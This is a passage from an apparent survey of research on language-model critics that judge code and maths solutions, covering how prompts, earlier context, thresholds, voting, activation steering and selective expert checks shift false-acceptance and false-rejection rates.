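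The critics sometimes gave a verdict and then an explanation that contradicted it. Jin and Chen used GPT-4o to compare the two and found 61 contradictions in GPT-4o's reviews. In 93% of them, GPT-4o had rejected a program and then written an explanation that supported the program. Gemini's reviews contained 147 contradictions, and in 88% of them Gemini had accepted a program and then described defects in it. A critic that explained first might have reached a different verdict, but Jin and Chen didn't test that order.

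They also sorted the reasons given for 4,190 false rejections. In 48.2%, the reason was an alleged logic error, often with no example of an input on which the program would fail. Requirements that weren't in the description accounted for 14.1%, nonexistent boundary errors (such as "less than" supposedly used in place of "less than or equal to") for 13.2%, and misreadings of the description for 11.7%. Most of the mistakes were about what the programs did or were supposed to do, and complaints about style, speed or numerical precision were rare.

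### Testing the proposed fix

If a critic supplies a corrected program, a computer can check whether the correction was needed. Jin and Chen built a filter that runs both the original and the corrected version on the benchmark's tests and on extra tests that GPT-4o writes from the description. The filter then follows these rules:

- If both versions pass and behave alike, it accepts the original, because the fix made no relevant difference.
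- If the original passes and the fix fails, it also accepts the original.
- If the original fails and the fix passes, it keeps the rejection.
- If both fail, it falls back on the benchmark's tests and lets the critic judge again, up to twice. It keeps the rejection if that doesn't settle the matter.

With the longest prompt, the filter reduced the five critics' average false rejection rate from 54.8% to 16.3% on HumanEval, from 69.0% to 28.9% on MBPP and from 51.0% to 24.0% on QuixBugs. No critic's false acceptance rate rose by more than 2.5 percentage points.

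These gains are little evidence of how well the critic judges without a reference, because the filter uses the same tests that define a correct program in the benchmark. A developer who had those tests could run them on the original program and ignore the critic. The remaining false rejections are also surprisingly common for a method with access to the answer. Some probably arose because GPT-4o's extra tests wrongly failed correct programs. A fairer trial would use only the extra tests in the filter and keep the benchmark's tests for scoring.

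### Instructions to be strict or lenient

Mazaheri and Mazaheri measured how adding a single instruction affects critics of mathematical solutions. They took 929 correct and 929 faulty solutions from ProcessBench, with the same mix of sources in each group, and sampled eight verdicts per solution with the critics' reasoning modes off. They counted any "incorrect" verdict on a faulty solution as a catch, even if the critic misidentified the step containing the error, which the original benchmark would not count.

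| Critic | False rejection | Faulty solutions caught | False acceptance | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 18.5% | 90.8% | 9.2% | 2.2 | −0.2 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 23.2% | 90.1% | 9.9% | 2.0 | −0.3 |
| Ministral-3-14B | 69.1% | 96.9% | 3.1% | 1.4 | −1.2 |

(The last two columns are calculated from the rates, and the false rejection rates come from a representative half of the correct solutions.)

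All three critics made more errors on correct solutions than on faulty ones. Ministral caught the most faulty solutions but had the lowest d', so its high catch rate came from strictness rather than skill. One of the researchers checked 50 of its false rejections by hand and judged 41 to be wrong, 8 defensible on a stricter reading and 1 a probable labelling error in the benchmark. The defensible ones included 7 of the 20 rejections for logical errors but none of the 21 for errors in arithmetic or algebra.

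The lenient instruction told the critic that such solutions very rarely contain subtle errors, and that reviewers are criticized far more for false alarms than for missed errors. It lowered the false rejection rate by 13.9 points for Ministral and 4.1 for Qwen3.6-27B. For Qwen3.6-35B-A3B the drop was only 1.8 points, which could be due to chance. A strict instruction raised that model's false rejection rate by 12.3 points, so the model was much easier to make stricter than more lenient. Adding a sentence that only restated the task raised the rate by 6.8 points, which suggests that some of the strict instruction's effect came from adding any sentence.

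Other kinds of judge can respond more strongly. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) reports on four models that label material safe or unsafe. Replacing a strict rubric with a lenient one changed between 32% and 70.5% of their verdicts, and at least 99% of those changes went from "unsafe" to "safe". The changes show that the models can follow an explicit change of standard, but they aren't necessarily errors, because a new rubric changes what counts as a violation.

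A strict instruction can also make scores less accurate, beyond moving a threshold. Habibullah, Alshoibi and colleagues (2026), in *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break*, had models mark the programming exams of 570 students using a reference solution and a marking scheme. Their "strict" instruction described a harsh teaching assistant who awards the minimum defensible score to incomplete or buggy work and never gives partial credit if the code doesn't run. For 14 of 17 open-weight models, it raised the average error to at least 8 points out of 35, while two human graders differed by 2.61 points on average. Three of the models gave almost every student zero.

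The damage came from the two rules about withholding credit. The "harsh" description alone changed the average error by less than two points in the three models tested. When the researchers replaced "harsh" with "fair" but kept the rules, one model still gave almost no marks. The ban on partial credit contradicted the marking scheme, and some models followed the scheme in their comments and the ban in their marks. In two sets of results that the researchers read by hand, 20% and 43% of the submissions marked zero had comments that listed partial credit.

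On a second exam, from another course, the same strict instruction made ten models less accurate and seven more accurate. Most of the models had graded that exam too generously under the neutral prompt, so the stricter grading partly corrected an existing error. The models were giving marks rather than accepting or rejecting answers, but the same reasoning applies to critics, and whether a strict instruction helps depends on how strict the critic was without it.

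### An earlier audit and repair

Developers can also shift a critic's balance between false acceptance and false rejection without intending to. Many systems have one model check a piece of work, repair what it flagged and then check the next piece in the same conversation. Mazaheri and Mazaheri tested this by placing a completed audit and repair of a different problem before the request. The critic had produced both itself, and the request that followed was character-for-character identical to the baseline request.

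For comparison, other runs began with an exchange of the same length in which the model restated a maths problem in its own words. Compared with this filler, the earlier audit and repair lowered false rejection by 4.0 points for Qwen3.6-27B, 3.6 for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and 8.8 for Ministral. It fell for all three models under all five wordings of the request, by 2.8 to 11.5 points. The filler had no clear effect on false rejection for two of the models and raised it by 1.6 points for Qwen3.6-27B, so extra text alone can't explain the drops.

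The critics also caught slightly fewer faulty solutions. Ministral's false rejection rate fell from 69.1% at baseline to 62.6%, and its catch rate fell from 96.9% to 95.7%. Its d' stayed at about 1.4, while its c moved from about −1.2 to −1.0. In all 15 combinations of model and wording, c moved towards leniency, and the change remained significant in 13 after correction for multiple tests. The change in d' was never significant. However, the test for d' was half as sensitive as the test for c, so discrimination may have improved slightly, and 13 of the 15 estimates were slightly positive.

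This leniency helped slightly because the critics had been too strict. Balanced accuracy rose in all fifteen combinations, and the rise was significant in six. The same shift would make a critic less accurate if it already accepted too much.

Mazaheri and Mazaheri tested which part of the exchange mattered. They replaced the repair with a turn in which the model restated its audit, and in other runs they used a faulty solution, so the model had a real error to correct. No single component explains the effect in every model. The repair's content mattered for the Qwen models but not for Ministral, which responded most to an audit that had reported an error.

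Two Gemma models behaved differently. Mazaheri and Mazaheri had excluded them before the main experiment because their false rejection rates barely changed under the strict instruction, the lenient one or the plain restatement. An earlier audit and repair had no clear effect on Gemma-4-26B and raised false rejection by 1.6 points on Gemma-4-31B. The exclusion was reasonable for studying what changes a critic's judgments, but it means the consistent result applies to critics already known to respond to framing. All five models were open-weight, and the only subject was mathematics.

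Letting the critics reason before answering mattered more than the earlier exchange. With reasoning on, false rejection fell from 18.5% to 6.3% for Qwen3.6-27B and from 23.2% to 5.9% for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, at about 18 times the output length. The earlier audit and repair still lowered these rates, by 1.3 and 1.1 points, which is roughly the same proportion as before. Again c moved towards leniency while d' showed no detectable change, but balanced accuracy no longer rose. (Ministral had no reasoning mode to switch on.)

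### Why a requested fix and a completed repair differ

Jin and Chen changed the request and the reply format, and found that critics flagged more when the prompt asked for a fix. Mazaheri and Mazaheri left both unchanged, and found that critics flagged less after a completed repair to another problem. The two results are compatible because the experiments changed different things.

In a smaller experiment, Mazaheri and Mazaheri told critics, with no earlier exchange in the conversation, what would happen after the audit. Qwen3.6-27B's false rejection rate was 2.8 to 3.2 percentage points higher when it was told that it would have to make an immediate repair *if* it reported an error than when it was told that it would have to make one whatever it reported. The conditional instruction resembles Jin and Chen's longest prompt, which also made the critic stricter. Avoiding work would have meant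 reporting fewer errors, since each report led to a repair. Whether the critic or another model would do the repair made no detectable difference.

The evidence for this link is only suggestive. A rise of three points in one model is much smaller than GPT-4o's rise of 52 points on MBPP, and the studies used different models and subjects. A direct test would give the same critics the same solutions with and without a completed repair in the context, and with and without a request for a fix. For now, the best-supported reading is that asking critics for a fix tends to make them stricter, while a completed fix in the context tends to make them more lenient, with exceptions in both cases.

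Announcing a repair to catch more errors can also reduce a critic's ability to tell correct answers from incorrect ones (d'). In all 13 comparisons where a stated future role significantly changed a Qwen model's d', d' fell.

### Earlier verdicts

Mazaheri and Mazaheri tested a rival prediction by including audits that reported an error. In *AMEL*, Temkit (2026) asked twelve models yes-or-no questions about whether code was ready for production, whether forum comments were appropriate and whether meals were healthy. Each item appeared either alone or after 5 to 50 earlier questions, whose answers were mostly "no", mostly "yes" or evenly split. The earlier questions and answers changed the model's usual answer in 15.3% of all comparisons and 29.3% of those about code. Answers shifted about twice as much on items where a model had been undecided as on the rest, and 50 earlier questions had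 no more effect than five.

Temkit concludes that judgments drift towards the prevailing answer, more strongly after a run of "no" than after a run of "yes". If so, a critic that has just reported an error should flag more, but Ministral did the opposite. Its false rejection rate fell by 4.1 to 5.9 points more after an exchange in which it had found and repaired an error in a solution than after an ordinary exchange, depending on the wording. The results for the other two models were unclear. On Qwen3.6-27B the test largely failed, because 37 of the 50 supposed repairs still ended by calling the solution correct.

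But Temkit's own figures are evidence against that conclusion. The study's bias score for a mostly-"no" history is the share of "no" answers after the history minus the share without it. The average was −0.113, so "no" became about 11 percentage points less common. It became 10 points less common after a balanced history, and "yes" became 5 points more common after a mostly-"yes" one. On average, all three histories made the models more likely to say yes.

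Two other results in *AMEL* fit this reading. GPT-4.1 Nano's average probability of approving a piece of code was 0.13 without a history, and it rose after both mostly-"no" and mostly-"yes" histories. In five examples about forum comments, the model rejected the comment all ten times when it appeared alone and approved it all ten times after a mostly negative history. On this reading, the apparent conflict comes from a misread sign, and *AMEL* supports Mazaheri and Mazaheri's finding that earlier judging makes models more lenient.

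Temkit also found that earlier judgments shift a model's answers more than earlier conversation about other things. On the code questions, 50 balanced judgments reduced "no" answers by 30 points for GPT-4.1 Nano and 45 for Llama 3.2 3B. Fifty exchanges about general knowledge reduced them by only 5 and 18 points. However, these shifts don't measure an increase in false acceptance, because "production-ready" is a loose standard, and five annotators often disagreed about which code items were clearly good, clearly bad or borderline.

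An experiment on refund decisions suggests why a run of rejections could make the next item look better. *Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions* (Yao, Yang et al., 2026) showed models three past cases before a borderline request and varied the cases' facts and recorded decisions separately. Changing the recorded decisions from "deny" to "approve" raised DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's approval rate by 41.7 percentage points. The facts had the opposite effect. When no decisions were shown, the model approved the request 26.2 percentage points less often after cases that deserved approval than after cases that deserved denial, perhaps because the request looked weaker beside stronger cases.

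The balance between the effects of the recorded decisions and the facts depended on how closely the past cases resembled the request. When the cases were near-copies of a different request under the same policy, the effect of the recorded decisions fell from 43 to 9 points, while the effect of the facts was still 22 points. Mazaheri and Mazaheri's earlier problems were unrelated to the one being judged, so comparison with faulty work may have had more influence than the earlier verdict.

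One of Mazaheri and Mazaheri's results fits this explanation less well. Ministral's 50 ordinary exchanges all concerned correct solutions, but it had wrongly reported an error in 33 of them. Its false rejection rate fell by 10.3 points after those 33 and barely changed after the other 17. Real differences in quality can't explain that, although the model's description of a supposed fault might work in the same way as a real fault.

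*Judged in Company* (2026) reports that when a judge assesses several items at once, the text of the other items and the verdicts already given on them both affect later verdicts. Lowering the earlier verdicts by one level changed between 8% and 54% of later decisions. Earlier scores can also reach a judge unnoticed. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) points out that a score may remain in the context as a tag on a revised draft or as a label from a previous stage. Temkit advises starting a new conversation for each item when a wrong verdict would have serious consequences. This removes the history but costs more to run.

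### Accounts of how the work was done

Critics often receive an account of the author's checks along with the work. A reassuring account might be expected to make a critic careless, but Chen and colleagues found that it made some critics stricter. They had five models review restaurant recommendations against a customer's requirements. Half the recommendations broke one requirement, and the critic always had a customer review that revealed the problem. Chen and colleagues varied only the account of how the assistant had reached its recommendation and whether each customer review carried the name of its restaurant. These are the pooled results without the names:

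| Account given to the critic | False rejection | Errors caught | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 99% | 2.42 | −0.94 |
| Four-step summary | 50% | 99% | 2.25 | −1.12 |
| Detailed check of each requirement | 60% | 100% | 2.66 | −1.59 |
| Detailed check plus a claim to have rechecked a key requirement | 60% | 100% | 2.68 | −1.58 |

Most of the rise in false rejection came from the three open-weight models. Qwen3-Next-80B's false rejection rate rose from 58% with no account to 96% with the most elaborate one, while the rates for two Claude Opus models rose from 22% to 30% and from 26% to 37%.

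The criterion clearly moved, but the steady d' is weaker evidence than it looks. The critics caught nearly every error, and small adjustments to rates near 100% largely determine d'. The assistant's claim to have checked plain evidence didn't make the critics ignore it, but the experiment can't show whether a confident account would hide an error that the critics had to work out for themselves.

Some of the strictness came from the way the evidence was presented. Without restaurant names, critics wrote in about 60% of their explanations for false rejections that they couldn't tell which restaurant a customer review described. Adding the names removed that complaint and lowered false rejection in every model. But more elaborate accounts still made the three open-weight models stricter, raising Qwen3-Next-80B's false rejection rate from 25% to 65%. That model's stated confidence didn't help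 identify its wrong rejections, averaging 94.4 out of 100 when it wrongly rejected a recommendation and 94.9 when it correctly accepted one.

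## Voting, thresholds and changes to a model's internal state

Some critics produce more informative scores than Qwen3-Next-80B's stated confidence. With such a score, a developer can adjust a critic's error rates without changing the prompt, by choosing how high a solution must score to pass. The developer can also combine several reviews of the same solution, alter the model's internal state while it writes, or use a better check on doubtful cases.

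### Scores and cut-offs

Suppose a critic gives each solution a score s, higher for solutions that look right, and accepts everything that scores at least t. Then

false acceptance rate = share of wrong solutions with s ≥ t

false rejection rate = share of right solutions with s < t

Raising the threshold t can only lower the false acceptance rate and raise the false rejection rate, so changing t trades one error for the other. Each value of t gives one pair of rates, and these pairs form a curve. Reducing both rates requires a score that ranks right solutions above wrong ones more often. The usual measure of ranking is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right solution outscores a randomly chosen wrong one, which is 50% for an uninformative score.

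A critic that answers only "yes" or "no" can still supply a score. The model assigns a probability to each possible next word, so s can be the probability of "yes" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Auditing the Judge*, tested this score on three open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, each judging its own answers to GSM8K and MATH problems. The AUROC ranged from 70% to 87%.

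They compared this score with a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations just before the verdict. They trained the probe on answers labelled right or wrong, then flagged the 5% of new answers that each method scored lowest. For Gemma 3 12B on GSM8K, the "yes" probability caught 26% of the wrong answers and flagged about 3.6% of the correct ones. The probe caught 49% and flagged about 2.2%, so it reduced both false acceptances and false rejections. It caught more wrong answers in all six combinations of model and dataset, though in one the gain was only 1.3 percentage points.

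AUROC can hide such differences because it averages over every possible cut-off. For Qwen2.5 7B on GSM8K, the probe had a slightly lower AUROC than the "yes" probability (86% versus 87%), but at a 5% budget the probe caught 40% of the errors and the "yes" probability caught 31%.

Even a good score achieves little on a small budget. If a share π of the answers is wrong, and reviewing a share b of them catches a share R of the errors, the share of wrong answers among the rest is

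π(1 − R) / (1 − b)

Llama 3.1 8B got 17.8% of the GSM8K problems wrong. When the "yes" probability was used to choose 5% of its answers for review, 16.5% of the remaining answers were wrong, compared with 14.5% when the probe was used.

The probe also needs labelled answers from the kind of problem it will judge. When Gulati and Wunder trained it on one dataset and tested it on the other, its AUROC fell in all six cases, and in five it did worse than the "yes" probability, which needs no training. The runs on the two datasets differed in numerical precision and length limits, so the change of problems may not be the only cause.

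### What calibration adds

A score is calibrated if it matches the frequency of correct solutions, so that 80% of the solutions scored 0.8 are correct. Recalibrating a score usually means stretching or squeezing the scale, which, as Gulati and Wunder point out, doesn't change the ranking of the solutions. A developer who flags the lowest 5% will therefore flag the same solutions as before, and the curve of false acceptance against false rejection will stay the same.

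Calibration makes a score readable as the probability that a solution is right, so a developer who won't accept more than a 20% chance of error can set t at 0.8 without trying other values. This works only while the base rate of wrong solutions matches that of the calibration set. Suppose half the solutions in that set are wrong, and a score of 0.8 means odds of four to one that a solution is right. If the share of wrong solutions then rises to 90%, and the critic scores right and wrong solutions as before, the odds fall to four to nine, and only 31% of the solutions with that score are right.

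Good calibration also doesn't imply good discrimination. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tested methods for detecting fabricated citations. One method only looked up each citation's digital identifier. Its confidence was better calibrated than that of ten of the twelve language models tested without tools, but it caught only 22% of the fabricated citations.

Some critics' scores are also too coarse for tuning a cut-off. *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026), which studies models that decide what an agent should store in its memory, reports that Gemma and Llama gave probabilities too close to 0 or 1 for a cut-off to be tuned. A Qwen model had a false admission rate of 96–99% when it admitted whatever it rated more likely true than false, but its scores were spread out enough to support a stricter cut-off.

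If a critic gives marks, averaging all the possible marks, weighted by their probabilities, gives a finer score than taking the most likely mark. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) gives an example in which a critic scored a right and a wrong attempt at the same task 100 times. The averaged score put the right attempt ahead 69 times on a five-point scale, with no ties, and 77 times on a twenty-point scale.

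### Temperature

In *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, Cacioli tested whether changing a model's temperature, which controls how randomly it picks each word, also moves the criterion. The test used 168,000 answers to factual questions from three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The models were answering questions, not judging solutions, and Cacioli used the average log-probability of each answer's tokens as the evidence that it was right.

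Temperature changed both the criterion and the discrimination. As it rose from 0.1 to 2.0, the criterion became steadily more cautious and AUROC rose by 7 to 15 percentage points, although the models had not become more knowledgeable. One model's accuracy fell from 59.2% to 33.6%, because a higher temperature changes the answer itself as well as the probabilities attached to it.

A critic reviews a fixed solution, so part of that problem disappears. For a critic that gives its verdict straight away, the effect of temperature follows from its definition. If the critic says "yes" with probability p at a temperature of 1, then at temperature T it does so with probability

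p^(1/T) / (p^(1/T) + (1 − p)^(1/T))

At a temperature of 2, a p of 90% becomes 75% and a p of 10% becomes 25%, so every verdict moves closer to 50%. A very lenient critic would flag more faulty solutions this way, but it would also flag more correct ones at random.

Cacioli's data also give a reason to measure a critic's curve instead of calculating it. In all 42 combinations of model, dataset and temperature, the evidence varied more for right answers than for wrong ones, but the simple formulas for d' and c require equal variation. If critics' scores behave similarly, the error rates at one cut-off won't reliably predict those at another.

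### Voting over repeated reviews

Running a critic several times gives a developer a choice of voting rules. Suppose that, on each run, the critic has a 20% chance of flagging any faulty solution and a 5% chance of flagging any correct one. These are the results for eight independent runs:

| Rule | Faulty solutions flagged | Correct solutions flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Single review | 20% | 5% |
| Reject if at least five reviews flag | 1% | under 0.1% |
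| Reject if any review flags | 83% | 34% |

A majority vote strengthens whichever verdict the critic usually gives. It removes occasional false alarms, but also the occasional correct flag from a critic that usually misses the error. Real solutions vary, and some errors are obvious enough for the critic to catch nearly every time, so the loss is rarely as severe as in the table.

In their 2026 paper on strictness, Zhou and colleagues tested majority voting on Hard2Verify with Qwen3-8B in reasoning mode, prompted to be a strict grader. Voting over eight reviews raised the share of correct solutions it accepted from 78.6% to 92.1%, but the share of faulty solutions in which it located the error rose only from 18.0% to 18.8%. The answer format may have contributed to this difference. The critic had to name the first faulty step, so votes to flag a solution could be split among several steps,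 while votes to pass it all counted for the same option.

Voting helped find errors on the easier problems in ProcessBench. With four reviews from Qwen3-8B with reasoning mode off, TNR rose by 2.7 to 4.8 points across the four subsets. TPR rose slightly on two subsets, stayed level on one and fell by 4.1 points on the hardest subset.

*Pessimistic Verification for Open Ended Math Questions* recommends the opposite rule, rejecting a proof as soon as any review finds an error. The veto vote across fourteen judges in Jain and colleagues' study was a milder form of this. In the best version, the critic reads the whole proof, then focuses on each half, then on each quarter, stopping at the first flag or after seven checks. On 1,000 graded olympiad solutions, GPT-5-mini's false acceptance rate fell from about 34% to 18%, while its false rejection rate rose from 8% to 15%. These rates imply that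 d' rose from about 1.8 to 1.9 and c fell from 0.5 to 0.1. So the method mostly made the critic stricter, with at most a small gain in discrimination.

The true cost in false rejections may be smaller. The researchers reviewed samples of correct solutions that the method had rejected and sorted the critics' objections:

| Critic | Critical error missed by the graders | Minor error | Baseless objection |
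|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| GPT-5 | 9 | 9 | 2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1 | 1 | 18 |

The researchers judged half of GPT-5-mini's apparent false rejections to be justified, but almost none of Qwen3-30B-A3B's. They were assessing their own method, so an independent check would be valuable. Still, the difference between the models suggests that rejecting on any flag suits strong critics better than weak ones.

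Extra reviews can help only if the critic sometimes notices the error. Barkallah and colleagues therefore also change what the critic reads. A model rewrites the proof as self-contained blocks, each stating its premises, conclusion and argument, and then checks each block separately. In a final call, a model decides which objections matter, following a written description of how strict to be. On research-level proofs with 24 known errors, one run of this method with GPT-5.5 found 66% of the errors, and 77% of its objections were correct. Reviewing the original proofs directly found 54% of the errors, and 76% of the objections were correct. Repeating the direct review found almost no additional errors, while repeating the block method raised the share of errors it found to 71%.

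After eight runs on Hard2Verify, the same method flagged 28% fewer correct steps per proof and found about as many of the faulty steps. When judging whole proofs, it caught more of the faulty ones, but its rejections weren't consistently more accurate.

### Steering the hidden state

At each layer, a language model computes a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, for every token it reads or writes. VerifySteer, a method from Zhou and colleagues, changes these numbers while the critic writes its review. The critics they studied usually write one paragraph about each step of a solution, with a blank line between paragraphs. In many mistaken reviews, the paragraph merely repeated a faulty calculation and approved it. Zhou and colleagues therefore suspected that the hidden state at the preceding paragraph break already contained the tendency to accept or reject the step.

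To find this tendency, they took 500 faulty solutions with the first wrong step labelled and had the critic review each one 16 times. They kept only the solutions that the critic had passed at least once and had also rejected at least once for the right step. In each of these reviews, they found the paragraph about the faulty step and recorded the hidden state at the break just before it. The strictness direction is a difference of two averages:

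d_strict = (average before true rejections) − (average before false acceptances)

The same solutions appear on both sides, so the difference should mainly reflect the coming verdict rather than the solution's content. A leniency direction, computed the same way from 500 correct solutions, is the average before true acceptances minus the average before false rejections.

While the critic reviews a new solution, the method replaces the hidden state h at each paragraph break with

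h′ = ‖h‖ · (h + αd) / ‖h + αd‖

Here d is one of the two directions, α is the strength of the push, and ‖h‖ is the length of h. The formula turns h towards d without changing its length.

Zhou and colleagues first steered Qwen3-8B at every paragraph break in every review, using the MATH part of ProcessBench. At the best combination of layer and strength, the strictness direction cut false acceptances by 33.3%, and the leniency direction cut false rejections by 56.5%. The effect was strongest around layer 22 of 36. Steering changed the content of the reviews as well as the verdicts. In one review, the critic had approved a solution that simplified (x − 16 + 100) − 25 to x + 44, but with steering it worked out that the result should be x + 59.

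Uniform steering is still a trade, because each direction reduces one error and increases the other. The adaptive version tries to avoid this by choosing when to steer:

1. Before the critic writes anything, a small trained network reads the hidden states of the prompt and estimates the probability that the solution is correct.
2. If the estimate is at or below a lower threshold (0.6 for Qwen3-8B on Hard2Verify), the method selects the strictness direction. If it is at or above an upper threshold (0.7), the method selects the leniency direction. Between the two, it doesn't steer. A one-directional variant uses only the strictness direction.
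3. At each paragraph break, the method measures the angle between the hidden state and the selected direction. It applies the update only if the two aren't already well aligned.

The table gives the results on Hard2Verify. As elsewhere in this paper, a rejection counts toward the TNR only if the critic also names the first faulty step.

| Method | Qwen3-8B, reasoning mode: TNR / TPR | FARE-20B: TNR / TPR |
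|---|---|---|
| Basic prompt | 12.8 / 94.0 | – |
| Critical prompt (for FARE-20B, its training prompt) | 18.0 / 78.6 | 28.5 / 76.2 |
| The same prompt, majority of eight | 18.8 / 92.1 | 28.3 / 87.3 |
| The same prompt, one-directional steering | 21.5 / 75.6 | 35.4 / 73.8 |
| The same prompt, two-directional steering | 21.5 / 76.2 | 37.3 / 81.0 |

Two-directional steering improved both rates for FARE-20B, a model trained specifically as an evaluator. For Qwen3-8B, combining the critical prompt with steering located the error in about 14 more of the 158 faulty solutions than the basic prompt did, but also rejected seven or eight more of the 42 correct ones.

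Whether steering makes Qwen3-8B a better critic depends on how one averages the two rates. Zhou and colleagues use the harmonic F1, which gives most weight to the lower rate. On that measure steering scores highest, at 33.4, against 31.2 for the majority vote and 22.4 for the basic prompt. On the plain average steering scores lowest, at 48.9, against 55.5 for the vote and 53.4 for the basic prompt. Steering used about a seventh of the computing that the vote required.

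The results on ProcessBench are more favourable. Compared with the critical prompt alone, two-directional steering raised Qwen3-1.7B's TNR by 1.7 to 4.9 points and its TPR by 6.7 to 10.8 points across the four subsets. For Qwen3-8B, it raised TNR on all four subsets and TPR on two. The grade-school results may slightly overstate the benefit because Zhou and colleagues used that subset to choose which layers to steer.

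Some of the benefit probably comes from the network in step 1, which is in effect a second critic trained on thousands of labelled solutions. When the researchers removed it and steered every review towards strictness, TPR fell. Gulati and Wunder's probes transferred poorly between datasets, so a developer would probably have to retrain this network for each new kind of problem. The method also requires access to the model's internals, so it cannot be used on models available only through a company's interface.

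### Sending the middle cases to a stronger check

A developer with a limited budget for expert review, or for another expensive check, can reserve it for solutions on which the critic's score is inconclusive. Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust the Cheap Check*, analyse a policy with two cut-offs. It rejects solutions that score below the lower one, accepts those above the upper one and sends the rest to a strong check. They assume that the strong check's verdict is always correct.

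They assign a weight λ₁ to the false acceptance rate and λ₂ to the false rejection rate, both relative to the share of solutions sent to the strong check. If the score w is calibrated, and shares α₀ and α₁ of the solutions are wrong and right, the three options for a solution have these expected costs:

- strong check: 1
- accept: (λ₁/α₀)(1 − w)
- reject: (λ₂/α₁)w

The best policy picks the option with the lowest expected loss for each solution. Accepting is better than checking when the score w exceeds 1 − α₀/λ₁, and rejecting is better than checking when w is below α₁/λ₂. If half the solutions are wrong, with λ₁ = 5 and λ₂ = 2, the policy accepts solutions that score above 0.9, rejects those that score below 0.25 and checks the rest.

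The policy needs fewer strong checks when the critic's scores are accurate and often close to 0 or 1. Calibration alone is not enough. A critic that gives every solution a score of 0.5 is perfectly calibrated in this example, but the policy would send every solution to the strong check.

Since real scores are seldom calibrated, Kiyani and colleagues designed an algorithm that learns the cut-offs as it goes. The developer sets a limit α for false acceptance and β for false rejection. Whenever a strong check shows that a solution is wrong, the upper cut-off moves by

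η(1 − α)/q if the score was above it, or −ηα/q if it was not

where η is the step size and q is the probability with which the algorithm was going to check that solution. With α at 5%, one wrong solution above the cut-off raises it as much as 19 below it lower it, if q is the same for all of them, so the cut-off settles where about 5% of wrong solutions score above it. The lower cut-off follows the same logic using correct solutions. The algorithm also sends a random few of the high- and low-scoring solutions to the strong check, since it would otherwise never learn that it was accepting wrong ones.

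Kiyani and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the false acceptance rate is at most α + Δ(N), where N is the number of wrong solutions so far and

Δ(N) = (1 + 2η/q_min)/(ηN) + √(2 log(4/δ)/(N q_min)) + log(4/δ)/(3N q_min)

The same bound holds for false rejection, with β and the number of correct solutions. The proof needs a fixed step size and a minimum probability q_min of checking any solution. It makes no assumption about the problems, the generator or the quality of the critic.

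The margin Δ is large at first. With η at 0.05, q_min at 10% and δ at 5%, it is 35 percentage points after 1,000 wrong solutions and 3 points after 100,000. In the experiments, the error rates came much closer to their limits than the proof guarantees. With both limits at 5% on MATH problems, the rates ended between 4.3% and 5.3%. The guarantee covers only the average over all solutions, so false acceptance could be well above the limit on hard problems and below it on easy ones. It also doesn't limit the number of strong checks.

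To measure the savings, Kiyani and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini solve small Sudoku puzzles one digit at a time while DeepSeek-Chat scored each move. A program that had the solution served as the strong check.

| Policy | Puzzles solved | Strong checks per puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Check every move | 44.2% | 5.32 |
| Both limits at 1% | 43.1% | 2.87 |
| Both limits at 10% | 39.0% | 1.24 |
| Critic's score only | 33.6% | 0 |

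With limits of 1%, the algorithm kept nearly all its accuracy with 46% fewer strong checks. On the hardest MATH problems, it reached 60% accuracy with 2 checks per problem, compared with 63.5% and 2.8 checks when it checked everything. The critic's AUROC was 74% on those problems, compared with 88% on easy ones, and accuracy rose roughly in line with the number of checks.

This kind of policy can reduce both errors, unlike a single cut-off, because the strong check adds new information. Kim and colleagues checked citations with a rule-based tool that settled the clear cases and passed the uncertain ones to GPT-5.1. The combination missed 2.6% of fabricated citations and flagged 3.9% of genuine ones, while GPT-5.1 alone missed 16.3% and flagged 41.1%. They regard this performance as an upper bound because they developed the tool alongside the benchmark.

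The policy is riskier when a critic is confidently wrong. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (2026) models a group of voters that usually err independently but sometimes fail together. When 90% of them err in a shared failure, 24% of unanimous votes are wrong, and checking only the closest votes leaves more errors (9.98%) than checking the same number at random (9.41%). Real critics also share errors. For example, all fourteen judges of student feedback missed the same 26% of invalid comments. Kiyani and colleagues' random checks offer some protection, because each confident mistake found raises the upper cut-off and sends more high-scoring solutions to the strong check.

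## What each error costs: results from theory and training

To use Kiyani and colleagues' policy, a developer must first decide how much worse a false acceptance is than a false rejection. The answer depends on whether the critic's verdict is used for filtering, scoring or training.

### The accuracy of accepted solutions

Suppose a generator is right with probability p. A share p·TPR of its attempts are right and accepted, and a share (1 − p)(1 − TNR) are wrong and accepted. The share of accepted solutions that are right is therefore

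p·TPR / (p·TPR + (1 − p)(1 − TNR))

Here are two critics filtering the work of a generator that is right 30% of the time:

| | Lenient critic | Strict critic |
|---|---|---|
| TPR | 95% | 60% |
| TNR | 20% | 90% |
| Attempts that are right and accepted | 28.5% | 18% |
| Attempts that are wrong and accepted | 56% | 7% |
| Accepted solutions that are right | 34% | 72% |
| Attempts per acceptance | 1.2 | 4 |
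| Attempts per right acceptance | 3.5 | 5.6 |

The lenient critic barely raises the share of right solutions above the generator's own 30%. The strict critic more than doubles the generator's share, although it rejects 40% of the right solutions. It also requires more compute, since the generator needs about four attempts per acceptance, compared with 1.2 for the lenient critic. The difference per right solution is smaller, because most of what the lenient critic accepts is wrong.

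Dividing the right acceptances by the wrong ones shows why false acceptance matters more here:

odds after filtering = odds before filtering × TPR / (1 − TNR)

The multiplier is 6 for the strict critic and 1.2 for the lenient one. If the strict critic stopped rejecting correct solutions, the accuracy of its accepted pool would rise from 72% to 81%. Halving its false acceptance rate instead, from 10% to 5%, would raise that accuracy to 84%.

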